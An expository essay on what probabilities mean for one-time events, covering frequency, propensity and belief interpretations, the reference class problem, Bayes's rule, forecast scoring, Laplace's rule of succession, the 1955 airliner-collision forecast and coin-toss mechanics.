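# Estimating the probability of events that happen only once

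## What a probability can mean for an event that happens only once

A single-case probability is a probability assigned to one particular event, such as the result of a named election, rather than to a type of event, such as rain in April. Astronomers, for example, publish the odds that a particular asteroid will strike a particular body. Engineers had to estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown before any power reactor had melted down, and historians argue over how near a past crisis came to war. These cases offer no run of similar trials to count, so the number has to come from a prior judgement, an analogy with other events, or a model of the event's causes. Philosophers and statisticians have disagreed for well over a century about what such a number means. Their disagreement affects what could count as evidence that an estimate is too high or too low.

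Before the 2020 United States presidential election, it made sense to ask how probable a win for Joe Biden was, and sensible answers lay between 0 and 1. But the frequency of a Biden win in that one election could only be 1 if he won, as he did, or 0 if he lost. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of the single case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the philosopher Alan Hájek lists that election, Kennedy's assassination and the last game of the 2019 NBA play-offs among events that are unrepeatable, not merely unrepeated.

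### Frequencies, actual and hypothetical

The simplest account treats a probability as a proportion. For the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, the probability of an attribute in a class was the share of the class's actual members that have it. This works well enough for insurers but fails for small classes. On this account, a coin tossed once has a probability of heads of 0 or 1, however fair it is, and a coin never tossed has no probability of heads at all. Every coin counts as biased after an odd number of tosses, since heads cannot make up exactly half of them. More tosses do not fully solve the problem. Hájek points out that a thousand tosses are also a single trial of the experiment of tossing a coin a thousand times, and nobody wants to say that the sequence that came up had probability 1.

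Other frequentists turned to hypothetical frequencies and defined the probability as the value that the proportion would approach if the trials went on forever. Richard von Mises, a mathematician who worked out a strict version of this view, accepted that it gives single events no probability. He held that probability belongs to infinite sequences, which he called collectives, and that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". Hájek replies that this reasoning rules out much more than von Mises allowed, because a million people are not an infinite sequence either and the phrase should therefore have no meaning for them.

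The hypothetical frequency for the 2020 election also depends on what the imagined reruns hold fixed, and counting outcomes can't settle that choice. Biden may win every rerun if the candidates, the pandemic, the weather and every voter's state of mind stay the same, but if all of them vary, the reruns are of a different election.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is a set of supposedly similar cases whose frequency someone uses to estimate the probability of a particular case. Any person or event belongs to many such classes, and their rates usually differ, so the estimate depends on the choice of class even when there are plenty of cases to count. John Venn saw this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century frequentist, discussed it as the problem of the reference class.

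Suppose a hospital has performed a certain operation on 1,000 patients over seventy, of whom 100 died within a year, and on 2,000 non-smokers, of whom 40 died within a year. Mary is seventy-four and does not smoke. Her risk is 10 per cent if we class her as a patient over seventy, but 2 per cent if we class her as a non-smoker. Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but neither of these classes contains the other, so we can't use his advice to choose between them. Non-smokers over seventy form a narrower class, but no one else in it has had the operation there, so its death rate will be either 0 or 1.

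A doctor might argue, perhaps correctly, that age matters more than smoking for this operation. That argument would rest on knowledge of how the operation kills people, which the two counts do not provide. One-time events are often harder to judge than Mary's case, because people disagree about whether any available class resembles the event closely enough to be worth counting.

### Propensities and generating processes

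Karl Popper gave up frequentism because he wanted to make sense of statements about single cases in quantum mechanics, such as that a particular radium atom has probability 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a situation to produce an outcome. His early version still depended on repetition, because a propensity was the tendency of a repeatable experiment to produce certain long-run frequencies. Later he and others attributed propensities to the single occasion. On this later view, a loaded die has a certain tendency to land on six on this throw, whether or not anyone throws it again.

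The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock objected that calling the property a propensity "does little to indicate just what this property is", and Donald Gillies, who accepts propensities for repeatable conditions, held that claims about single-case propensities are untestable. These are fair objections to propensity as a definition of probability, but Popper's shift of attention to the conditions that produce an event is still useful. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, quotes Popper's demand that frequentists characterise a sequence of trials by "a set of generating conditions". One can study such conditions even if they have operated only once, or never.

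The generating process of an outcome is the physical, biological or social mechanism that produces it or fails to. A process model is an explicit description of that process from which someone can calculate a probability. For a coin toss, the process is a hand flipping the coin and the coin spinning. For an election, it includes millions of people deciding whether to vote, and a model might combine polls with an estimate of how far off polls usually are.

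A process model can use information about common events to assign a probability to a rare one. Hájek illustrates this with David Lewis's account of chance, on which chances are whatever the best overall system of laws implies. An atom of some very rare kind may decay only once in the history of the universe. If one law gives the decay rates of many kinds of atoms as a function of, for example, their atomic number, the same law gives the rare atom's decay a chance between 0 and 1. This approach helps more when the rare event shares more of its process with common ones. Hájek's hardest case is the universe itself. Some cosmologists think that chance settled whether it is open or closed, and either result seems compatible with any chance between 0 and 1.

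### Degrees of belief

Another tradition treats a probability as a description of the uncertainty of the person who gives it. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online explainer, gives the example of a coin that has landed but is still hidden under someone's hand. The coin already shows either heads or tails, so a person who gives heads a probability of 50 per cent is expressing their own ignorance and a willingness to bet at even odds. On this view, single events pose no special difficulty, and probabilities apply to past events as well as future ones.

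Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the idea its modern form between the world wars. In de Finetti's version, your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Inconsistent prices can guarantee a loss. Someone who pays 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if Biden wins, and 0.50 for a ticket that returns 1 if he does not, spends 1.10 and gets back 1 whatever happens. Gamblers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a Dutch book can be made against anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and a later theorem established that none can be made against anyone whose degrees of belief follow them.

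The betting interpretation has limits, some of them serious for catastrophes. Hájek reports that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet on the end of the world and would have won a million pounds if he was right. It is hard to infer a degree of belief from the price of a bet that nobody could collect on. One fix is to ask what price would be fair, without any actual bet.

The larger worry is that coherence is such a weak requirement. A person could give probability 0.999 to an absurd hypothesis, adjust every other belief to match, and never face a Dutch book. Ramsey saw that something more was necessary and looked for it in habits of judgement. If someone habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best degree of belief for that habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. This standard is sensible,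 but it depends on a frequency in a class, so we still need a reason to treat yellow toadstools as the right class for a particular toadstool.

Hájek has made this into a general argument that every theory of probability faces the reference class problem. Popper's propensities belong to a kind of experimental set-up, and the same throw belongs to many kinds. In logical theories, evidence supports a hypothesis to a fixed degree, but that degree depends on the language in which people describe the evidence. A theory of belief can avoid the problem by accepting any coherent number, but then it gives no reason to let the number guide action. Hájek calls accounts that avoid the problem this way "no-theory" theories. His own remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. Mary has a risk given her age and a risk given that she doesn't smoke, but no unconditional risk. The two figures therefore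 don't contradict each other, though Hájek concedes that Mary must still decide which one to act on.

The point has also come up in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors avoid some of the trouble by reading a probability for an individual patient as a credence, or degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, answers that the real problem is deciding which objective considerations the judgement should rest on. That seems right, because a doctor whose credence is 10 per cent still has to explain why it is not 2 per cent.

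### Probabilities as the outputs of models

Höltgen proposes that all of these are probabilities of one sort, and that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone first constructs an abstraction of the situation, keeping a few features and dropping the rest, and then feeds it to a predictor, a rule that turns features into numbers. In a rain forecast, the abstraction is a set of measurements and the predictor is a computer model. The 87 per cent risk of breast cancer that doctors gave Angelina Jolie also fits this description. They presumably treated her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation, then looked up the rate among such women.

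Even the odds in a casino depend on a model. A gambler who gives each pocket of a roulette wheel the same probability is ignoring the speed of the ball. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that took such factors into account and predicted outcomes better than the uniform odds, and they used it in casinos. Gamblers at the same table could therefore assign different probabilities to the same spin, depending on the model they used.

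It follows that there is no true probability of Jolie's illness to discover, and Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is not really a problem. Different methods do well on different sets of events, and users should pick the method likely to do well on the sets they care about. This is good advice for an insurer. There is also a constructive argument that disagreement between models shrinks when there are many cases to predict. Suppose two models of hospital readmission both match the records for every group that anyone has checked, yet often differ by 0.2 or more about individual patients. Among all the patients for whom the first model's figure is at least 0.2 higher, the two models' averages also differ by at least 0.2, so at least one average must be off from the actual readmission rate by 0.1 or more. The analyst can shift that model's predictions for the group and so reduce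 its overall squared error. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so after a limited number of such repairs the models agree about nearly everyone.

The argument needs a group large enough to have a measurable rate. Two forecasters who gave Biden a 0.6 and a 0.8 probability of winning also had a region of disagreement, but it contained only one election. Biden won, so the rate in that group was 1, but a rate based on one case does not show that either forecaster was wrong. The reference class problem is manageable for the hospital because it has many cases, but it remains for an event that happens only once.

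Some writers conclude that truly novel events have no probability. They call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and Höltgen interprets it as the absence of a trusted prediction method. *Can we always assign, and make sense of, subjective probabilities?*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an estimate can still be better than none, because some numbers are clearly worse than others. A new virus has no exact precedent, but it is plainly more likely to kill between 0 and 1 billion people than between 1,000 and 1,001 billion, which is far more than everyone alive. The post recommends assembling several loose reference classes, weighting each by how closely it resembles the case, and adjusting the result with an "inside view", a judgement based on how the thing itself would work.

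The weak point is precision. The post quotes the writer Chris Smith, who imagines asking several atheists how probable an all-powerful god is. One might say 10 per cent, another 1 per cent and another 0.001 per cent. All three are low, but they could lead to very different decisions. Ruling out absurd values is much easier than choosing among low ones, and for rare disasters people usually need to choose among low ones.

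### Bayes's rule

Whatever probability means, there is a standard rule for changing it when evidence arrives. Write P(H) for the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence in question counts, and P(E | H) for the likelihood, the probability of observing evidence E if H is true. Bayes's rule gives the updated, or posterior, probability:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Write the same equation for the hypothesis that H is false, divide the first by the second, and P(E) drops out. What remains is the odds form:

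posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the likelihood of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under the other.

Suppose a volcanologist thinks a long-quiet volcano has a 1 per cent chance of erupting this year, which is odds of 1 to 99. Instruments then detect a swarm of shallow earthquakes. The volcanologist judges that such a swarm has probability 0.6 if an eruption is coming and 0.05 if not, so the Bayes factor is 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12. Multiplying the prior odds by 12 gives posterior odds of 12 to 99, a probability of about 10.8 per cent.

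A colleague who accepts the same Bayes factor but started from 0.1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 999, ends at odds of 12 to 999, or about 1.2 per cent. The two scientists' odds differed by a factor of about ten before the swarm and differ by the same factor after it. Three independent pieces of evidence of this strength would multiply the odds by 1,728, taking the first scientist to 95 per cent and the second to 63, so both would consider an eruption more likely than not. The starting point matters less as evidence accumulates, but one-time events often provide only a single weak observation, and then the answer depends mostly on the prior. A prior may come from a formula, such as the rule of succession for unbroken records, but the formula has its own assumptions.

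The likelihoods also need a basis. The figure of 0.6 might be the share of past eruptions that began with such a swarm, which requires choosing a class of volcanoes to include. It might instead come from a process model of rising magma.

Bayes's rule also uses the chance of the evidence given the hypothesis to calculate the chance of the hypothesis given the evidence. This causes no problem for degrees of belief but is awkward for propensities, as the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1985. A sick patient may have a tendency to test positive, but it makes little sense to say that a positive test has a tendency to have come from a sick patient. Anyone who asks how likely a past outcome was should therefore distinguish how strongly the conditions of the time tended to produce it from how confident we should now be about what those conditions were.

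### Scoring forecasts of unlike events

One person can forecast an election, a court ruling and an eruption, and others can check these forecasts as a set even though the events have no generating process in common. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70 per cent of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70 per cent probability should happen. Höltgen uses a broader definition, under which a set of forecasts is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

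Two invented forecasters illustrate the difference.

| Event | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A governing party wins re-election | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A space probe lands safely | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A court strikes down a law | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Two states sign a treaty | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A quiet volcano erupts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Brier score | 0.188 | 0.240 | |

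Both forecasters expected three events and three occurred, so both are calibrated in Höltgen's sense. B achieved this by giving every event the same probability. A's forecasts distinguish one event from another, a quality that statisticians call sharpness. The Brier score rewards sharpness, and it can be split into a part that measures calibration and a part that measures sharpness.

The Brier score also discourages forecasters from stating probabilities they don't believe. If an event has probability p and a forecaster states q, the average score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. But this is an average over many events. On a single event, the forecast nearest the outcome always scores best, whatever the evidence was. B did better than A on the court ruling because 0.6 is nearer to 0 than 0.7 is, and a forecaster who knew nothing about the case and said 0 would have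 beaten them both. A good total also doesn't show that each forecast was good. If A had given the volcano 0.4 and the treaty 0.2, the sum would still be 3.0.

It can take hundreds of forecasts to tell which of two nearby estimates is more accurate. Suppose a series of independent events each have probability 0.6, and one forecaster always says 0.6 while another always says 0.7. The first has an average advantage of only 0.01 per event, while the difference between their scores on any one event has a standard deviation of about 0.1. It takes about 400 events for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. The problem is worse for small probabilities, because a thousand forecasts of one in a thousand should on average include only one event that happens, and may easily include none. Höltgen cites a finding that even inexperienced weather forecasters can be calibrated, except on extreme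 predictions, which matter most for rare disasters.

A good record is still some reason for trust. Höltgen proves that if a method's average error over a large population of forecasts is 0.2, at most about 0.4 per cent of samples of 500 would make the error look smaller than 0.05. Good performance on a large sample is therefore a reasonable guide to performance on the population from which it came. It is doubtful whether that performance carries over to a unique event. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections and treaties may not be any good at eruptions, let alone nuclear war, and deciding which earlier forecasts are relevant means choosing a reference class again, this time of forecasts. Höltgen acknowledges this and thinks calibration on a handful of grave decisions is too much to hope for, though past success still gives some support to the next prediction.

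A record can also mislead because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. If bookmakers had taken bets on the world ending at every eclipse, anyone able to read their ledgers would see that the bookmakers had won every time, whether the world had been in very little danger or a great deal.

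## The sunrise: estimating from an unbroken record

Suppose someone has a record of every sunrise for thousands of years but knows nothing about why the sun rises. How confident should this person be that it will rise tomorrow? Richard Price raised the question in 1763, when he published an essay on probability by his late friend Thomas Bayes. Pierre-Simon Laplace answered it with a formula now called the rule of succession. The formula requires only a record and a prior, not a model of why the sun rises.

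### The rule of succession

Let p be the unknown probability that the sun rises on a given day. Assume that p is the same every day and that, for a given p, the days are independent. Laplace represented complete ignorance of p by a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over all values from 0 to 1.

If the sun has risen on s days out of n, the likelihood of that record is proportional to p^s (1 − p)^(n − s). Because the prior is uniform, the posterior distribution of p has the same shape. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is the average value of p under the posterior:

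P(sunrise tomorrow) = ∫ p^(s+1) (1 − p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of p^a (1 − p)^b over that range is a! b! ÷ (a + b + 1)!. The top line is therefore (s + 1)! (n − s)! ÷ (n + 2)!, and the bottom line is s! (n − s)! ÷ (n + 1)!. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

P(sunrise tomorrow) = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The result is the same as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before starting to count. The probability is 1/2 with no record, 2/3 after one sunrise and 11/12 after ten.

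Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days. The rule then gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. Under the same assumptions, the probability of m more sunrises in a row after n without a failure is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). For another 5,000 years this is almost exactly 1/2, so anyone who accepts Laplace's odds for tomorrow should also accept a roughly even chance that the sun will fail to rise some day in the next 5,000 years.

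Laplace did not believe this himself, adding in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) that the odds would be far greater for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons and saw that nothing at present could interrupt it. The uniform prior cannot reflect this knowledge because it assigns zero probability to p being exactly 1.

A small change to the prior can greatly change the estimate. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 10 per cent to the hypothesis that a law of nature makes the sun rise every day, and spreads the other 90 per cent uniformly over p. An unbroken record of n days has probability 1 if there is such a law and 1/(n + 1) if there isn't, so the Bayes factor is n + 1, or 1,826,214. The record moves the odds from 9 to 1 against the law to about 203,000 to 1 in favour. With this prior, the chance of no sunrise tomorrow is about one in 370 billion instead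 of one in 1.8 million, and the chance of a failure in the next 5,000 years is about one in 400,000 instead of a half. The record is the same as before, but the observer now also needs a reason to take such a law seriously, which an understanding of the Earth's rotation would provide.

### Events that have never happened

The rule of succession also applies to an event that has never occurred. If the event counts as a success, then s = 0 and its probability at the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

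Statisticians who prefer not to choose a prior often use the rule of three. Suppose 300 patients take a new drug and none has a severe reaction. If every patient's risk were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^300. By convention, statisticians reject values of p that would make the probability less than 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for n patients, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, which is about 1 per cent for the drug.

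This limit is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, because the 300 patients are compatible with a risk of one in 200 or one in a million. The 3/n approximation is a little too high for short records. After ten trials without the event it gives 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent. Starting from a uniform prior gives nearly the same result, a 95 per cent probability that p is below about 3/(n + 1).

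Engineers who assess industrial accidents usually need a single figure. Freeman (2011), in *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*, found 13 ways to assign a yearly frequency to an event that has not occurred, and recommended three of them for records of ten years or more. One is 1/(3n), where n is the number of years on record. Another is 1.3863/(2n), or about 0.69/n, the rate at which n years without the event would have a probability of one half. The third, 1 − 0.5^(1/n), appears to be the same calculation with each year treated as a separate trial.

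After ten quiet years, the methods give these yearly figures:

| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0/n | 0 |
| Freeman's simplest formula | 1/(3n) | 3.3% |
| Rate that gives the quiet record an even chance | 0.69/n | 6.9% |
| Rule of succession | 1/(n + 2) | 8.3% |
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 3/n | 30% |

Even without the zero and the upper limit, the highest estimate is two and a half times the lowest. For a long record, each formula amounts to dividing an imagined number of events (a third, 0.69, one, or three) by the number of years. Because no events have occurred, that imagined number can't be determined from the data and has to come from a convention or a prior.

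### Cutting the record into trials

These formulas also require a count of trials. Days are a natural unit for sunrises, but earthquakes have no such unit because one can strike at any moment. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake, where architects want to know the chance of one in the next ten years.

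Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the quiet decade as a single trial. The rule of succession gives her a chance of (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 1/3 for an earthquake in the next decade. Her assistant Byron treats the same decade as ten yearly trials. He multiplies the chances of a quiet year, updating after each one, and gets 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21 for another quiet decade. That leaves a chance of 10/21, or about 48 per cent, for an earthquake. If they cut the record into N equal slices, the chance of an earthquake is N ÷ (2N + 1). Monthly slices give 49.8 per cent, and the figure approaches 1/2 as the slices get finer.

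Ada and Byron disagree because a uniform prior for each decade is a different assumption from a uniform prior for each year. Before looking at the record, Ada gives an earthquake in any decade a probability of 1/2. Byron's prior probability for ten quiet years is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so he starts out 91 per cent sure of an earthquake in any decade. With daily slices he would have started out more than 99.9 per cent sure. Finer slices build in a stronger belief that earthquakes are frequent, even though they look like a more careful use of the data.

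Sevilla and Erdil avoid this problem by treating time as continuous instead of dividing it into trials. They assume that events arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, which is called a Poisson process. The chance of no events in t years is then e^(−λt). They also need a prior for λ, and they require one that doesn't depend on whether we measure time in years or days. If a change of units multiplies rates by c, the prior density f must satisfy c f(cλ) = f(λ) for every c. Only a density proportional to 1/λ does so.

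This prior gives as much weight to rates between 0.001 and 0.01 a year as to rates between 0.1 and 1. Its total weight is infinite, so statisticians call it improper, but a single observed event makes the posterior an ordinary distribution. After S events in T years, the chance of no events in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S).

Unfortunately the method breaks down when S = 0. The formula then gives a probability of 1 that nothing will happen, however long we wait. The 1/λ prior puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero, and a quiet record can't rule those out. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event, much as Laplace's rule does, and the formula becomes

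P(at least one event in the next t years) = t ÷ (T + t)

As the time slices become infinitely thin, Laplace's rule approaches the same result. After ten years without an event, the chance of one is 1/11 in the next year and 1/2 in the next ten.

The answer no longer depends on how we slice time, but it still depends on the prior. Adding one imaginary event is equivalent to replacing the 1/λ prior with a flat one, which gives equal density to every rate from zero upwards and so favours high rates over low ones. If we add some other number, *a*, of imaginary events, the chance of a quiet period is (1 + t/T)^(−*a*), which is also the same whether we count in years or days. With a third of an event instead of one, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade falls from 50 per cent to 21. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their rule gives poor guidance when we have good reason to expect a long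 wait and have watched for only a short time, and they advise forecasters in that position to build what they know into the prior.

The estimates differ less as more events are recorded. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. With only the three most recent such earthquakes as data, the 1/λ prior gave 62 per cent and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76 per cent. With 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, the 1/λ prior gave 56 per cent and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave about 60 per cent.

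### The forecast of airliner collisions

A well-known forecast from the 1950s seems to show that an estimate of this sort can work. According to Goldman's *Bayes' Gift*, the head of the Insurance Company of North America asked his chief actuary, Laurence Longley-Cook, at a Christmas party in 1954 how likely it was that two passenger planes would collide in mid-air. Longley-Cook found some general data on airline accidents and replied on 6 January 1955 that, "other conditions remaining equal", the company should expect between zero and four collisions in the coming decade. He thought the risk was too large to leave out of the price of insurance and considered reinsurance essential.

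Goldman takes the forecast from *Our Yesterdays*, E. J. Moorhead's history of the actuarial profession in North America. In *Actuaries as Heroes*, Jaffe (2013) quotes the forecast as referring to "air carrier-to-air carrier collisions", so it did not cover an airliner hitting a private or military plane.

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Another two collided over New York on 16 December 1960. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Douglas DC-8 and Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation*, the second collision killed 128 people aboard and six on the ground, making it the worst air disaster up to that time.

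The official record contradicts Goldman's statement that no such collision had occurred before the forecast. In January 1961 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), a US government agency, published a count of mid-air collisions since 1938. It lists five between two airline aircraft, three of them before the forecast: over Maryland in 1946, at Oakland, California, in 1951, and over Indiana in 1953. The only deaths in those three were of three crew members at Oakland, during instrument training. In all, the CAB counted 19 mid-air collisions involving at least one airline aircraft by the end of 1954, including one in Washington in 1949 that killed all 55 people aboard an Eastern Air Lines plane.

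Three collisions in 17 years is an average of about 1.8 per decade. If that were the true rate, about 97 per cent of decades would have between 0 and 4 collisions. An ordinary count would therefore have been enough to support Longley-Cook's range.

Goldman says that he actually used the ideas of Arthur Bailey, an actuary who had connected Bayes's rule to a method insurers call credibility. An insurer that has only a short record for one client mixes it with the experience of the whole industry:

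new rate = Z × client's own rate + (1 − Z) × industry rate

Here Z = n ÷ (n + K), where n is the number of observations and K depends on how much the underlying risks vary. Laplace's rule is a special case, with K = 2 and an "industry rate" of 1/2. Bailey's approach replaces the arbitrary 1/2 with a rate from related cases, which is a clear improvement if the cases are in fact related. For Longley-Cook, those would have been other kinds of airline accident.

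Gesmann (2015), in *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet*, reconstructs the estimate more simply with the rule of succession. Five years without a collision give a 1/7, or 14 per cent, chance of one in the next year, with an upper limit of 39 per cent. This limit rounds up to four collisions in ten years, the top of Longley-Cook's range. However, the CAB's list includes collisions in 1951 and 1953, so the five years were not free of collisions. With those two counted, the rule gives 3/7, or 43 per cent.

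Gesmann also compared the 14 per cent with the 11 collisions between 1955 and 2015 that each killed more than 100 people, a rate of about 18 per cent a year. Gesmann repeated the comparison at a workshop, and the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) records it as a sign that the prediction was not bad. It is weak evidence because the reference class changed. Longley-Cook's forecast concerned collisions of any severity over ten years, while the later count covers only the deadliest ones, worldwide, over sixty.

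The CAB's figures are a better test, though they cover only the first six of the forecast's ten years. They include two collisions between airliners, which is within the forecast range. But a forecast of 1 to 3, or of 0 to 10, would also have fitted, so the result is little evidence of whether Longley-Cook's method was good.

### When the process changes

Longley-Cook made his forecast on the condition that other things remained equal. All these formulas likewise assume that the process behind the past record will continue unchanged. They use only the number of events and the length of the record, so the order of events doesn't affect their estimates.

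A constant rate would underestimate the danger as air traffic grew, because doubling the number of planes flying independently through the same airspace roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet. The Grand Canyon collision then led to changes that tended to reduce the danger. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, the forerunner of today's FAA, in 1958, and the government expanded radar and air traffic control.

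To judge the effect of such changes, an analyst needs to know how collisions happen, as well as how many there have been. The CAB's records help a little. Of the 32 collisions that involved an airline aircraft, 27 happened in generally good visibility, and 11 happened near an airport as one or both planes were coming in to land. Pilots were evidently failing to avoid each other even when the weather allowed them to see, which is a reason to expect radar and better control from the ground to reduce the risk.

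Insurers still have this problem. At the National Academies workshop, Gesmann said climate change was casting doubt on models built from historical weather data, and self-driving cars were having a similar effect in motor insurance. Insurers in both fields now try to work out how much weight to give their old records.

Sometimes there is a good reason to assume a constant rate. According to physics, a radium atom's chance of decaying in the next year is the same however long it has lasted. An unbroken record can't justify this assumption by itself, since it may fit a low, steady risk and a rising one about equally well.

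Even a record of sunrises can mislead. In Tromsø, in Arctic Norway, the sun stays below the horizon from late November to mid-January. A visitor who arrived at the start of August and counted 115 sunrises in a row would, using Laplace's rule, give the next one a probability of 116/117, or just over 99 per cent. Within days the sun would stop rising. Someone who knows the town's latitude and the tilt of the Earth's axis can instead calculate the date of the last sunrise of the year.

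## Coin flips and rare language-model outputs: probabilities derived first and counted afterwards

A tossed coin obeys physical laws as strict as those that fix the date of Tromsø's last sunrise. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a coin-flipping machine, and according to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), he found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands the same way. People can't repeat a launch that precisely, so they can't predict the result, but they can derive its probability from the mechanics. Because coin tosses are easy to repeat, they can then check the derivation by counting the results.

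### How a predictable process can have stable odds

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained in the 1890s how a deterministic process can still have stable odds. His argument, called the method of arbitrary functions, is easiest to follow with a wheel.

A wheel has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black. A player always starts it from the same position, and a faster spin carries it farther before it stops. The colour at the pointer wins. As the speed increases, the winning colour alternates, so the possible speeds form thin red and black bands. A player whose speeds vary across many bands will hit red bands about as often as black ones.

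The player's habits matter surprisingly little. Suppose the wheel always makes between four and six turns, and the player strongly favours hard spins, so that the probability density rises in a straight line from zero at four turns to its maximum at six. Counting from four turns, each red sector comes just before a black one, and the black one is always slightly more probable. Adding up the red sectors gives

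P(red) = 1/2 − 1/(4N)

where N is the number of red sectors that pass the pointer between four turns and six, here 36. Red therefore has a probability of 49.3 per cent. For a player with the opposite habit, whose density falls steadily from four turns to six, the figure is 50.7 per cent. If the wheel had only one red half and one black half, N would be 2, and the two players' chances of red would be 37.5 and 62.5 per cent.

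The same holds for other habits. If the density has a single peak, P(red) differs from 1/2 by at most the height of the peak multiplied by the width of one sector. Thinner sectors make this bound smaller, so estimating P(red) requires less knowledge of the player.

The philosopher Michael Strevens has developed this idea into a general account of where such probabilities come from. They arise when every small range of starting conditions contains the same proportion that lead to a given outcome. If every red sector were twice as wide as the black one beside it, almost any player would get red about two-thirds of the time. Because the two-thirds comes from the wheel, it looks like a physical tendency of the kind Popper had in mind.

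The argument still needs a weak assumption about the player, that the density does not change much from one band to the next. A player skilled enough to aim for a particular band would break this assumption, and so does Diaconis's machine.

### From the wheel to the coin

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed an ideal coin toss, in which a very thin coin spins end over end around a horizontal axis, meets no air resistance and doesn't bounce. A coin tossed upward at speed u and caught at the same height spends 2u/g seconds in the air, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At s turns per second, it makes 2us/g turns. It lands with its starting face up if this number differs from a whole number by less than a quarter.

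A coin thrown upwards at 2.45 metres per second stays in the air for half a second. At 20 turns per second, it makes ten turns and lands showing the face it started with. At 21 turns per second, it makes ten and a half turns and lands showing the other face. So a 5 per cent change in either the spin or the upward speed is enough to reverse the result, and few people can control a toss that finely.

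The bands get thinner as the coin goes faster, just as they do on the wheel. *Coin Toss Randomness* (2021), a post on a mathematics blog, describes Keller's result for fast tosses as an equal division of the starting speeds between heads and tails. But according to Physics Today (2011), the ideal coin becomes fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin. In a slow toss, where the coin turns over once or twice, the bands are wide and the tosser's habits matter.

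### Why a wobbling coin favours its starting side

Real coins also wobble. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out the consequences in a 2007 paper, after announcing the result in 2004. Science News quoted Diaconis at the time as saying that "you can't toss a coin fairly", however hard you throw it.

An imaginary arrow sticking straight out of the face that starts on top shows how the coin moves. In Keller's toss, the arrow swings around a vertical circle and spends half its time pointing above the horizontal. In a wobbly toss, it circles a tilted axis that keeps its direction throughout the flight, and the angle between the arrow and the axis, ψ, stays constant. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the bias by the position of the arrow's circle in a wobbly toss. More of that circle usually lies in the upper half of the sphere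 of possible directions, where the starting side faces up.

The size of the bias follows from some trigonometry. The arrow starts out vertical, so the axis is also at an angle ψ to the vertical. When the arrow has moved through an angle φ around its circle, its height is

cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos φ

The starting face is on top whenever this is positive. For ψ between 45 and 90 degrees, the share of the circle where that is true is

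1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

with the arcsine in radians. At 90 degrees the share is exactly 1/2, which is Keller's fair toss. At 80 degrees it is about 51 per cent. At 45 degrees or less the coin never turns over, although it may appear to. Because cot²ψ can't be negative, no tilt in either direction favours the opposite face.

The coin goes around this circle many times before someone catches it, so the method of arbitrary functions applies again. The coin is slightly more likely to land with its starting face up, as if that face's sectors on the wheel were slightly wider.

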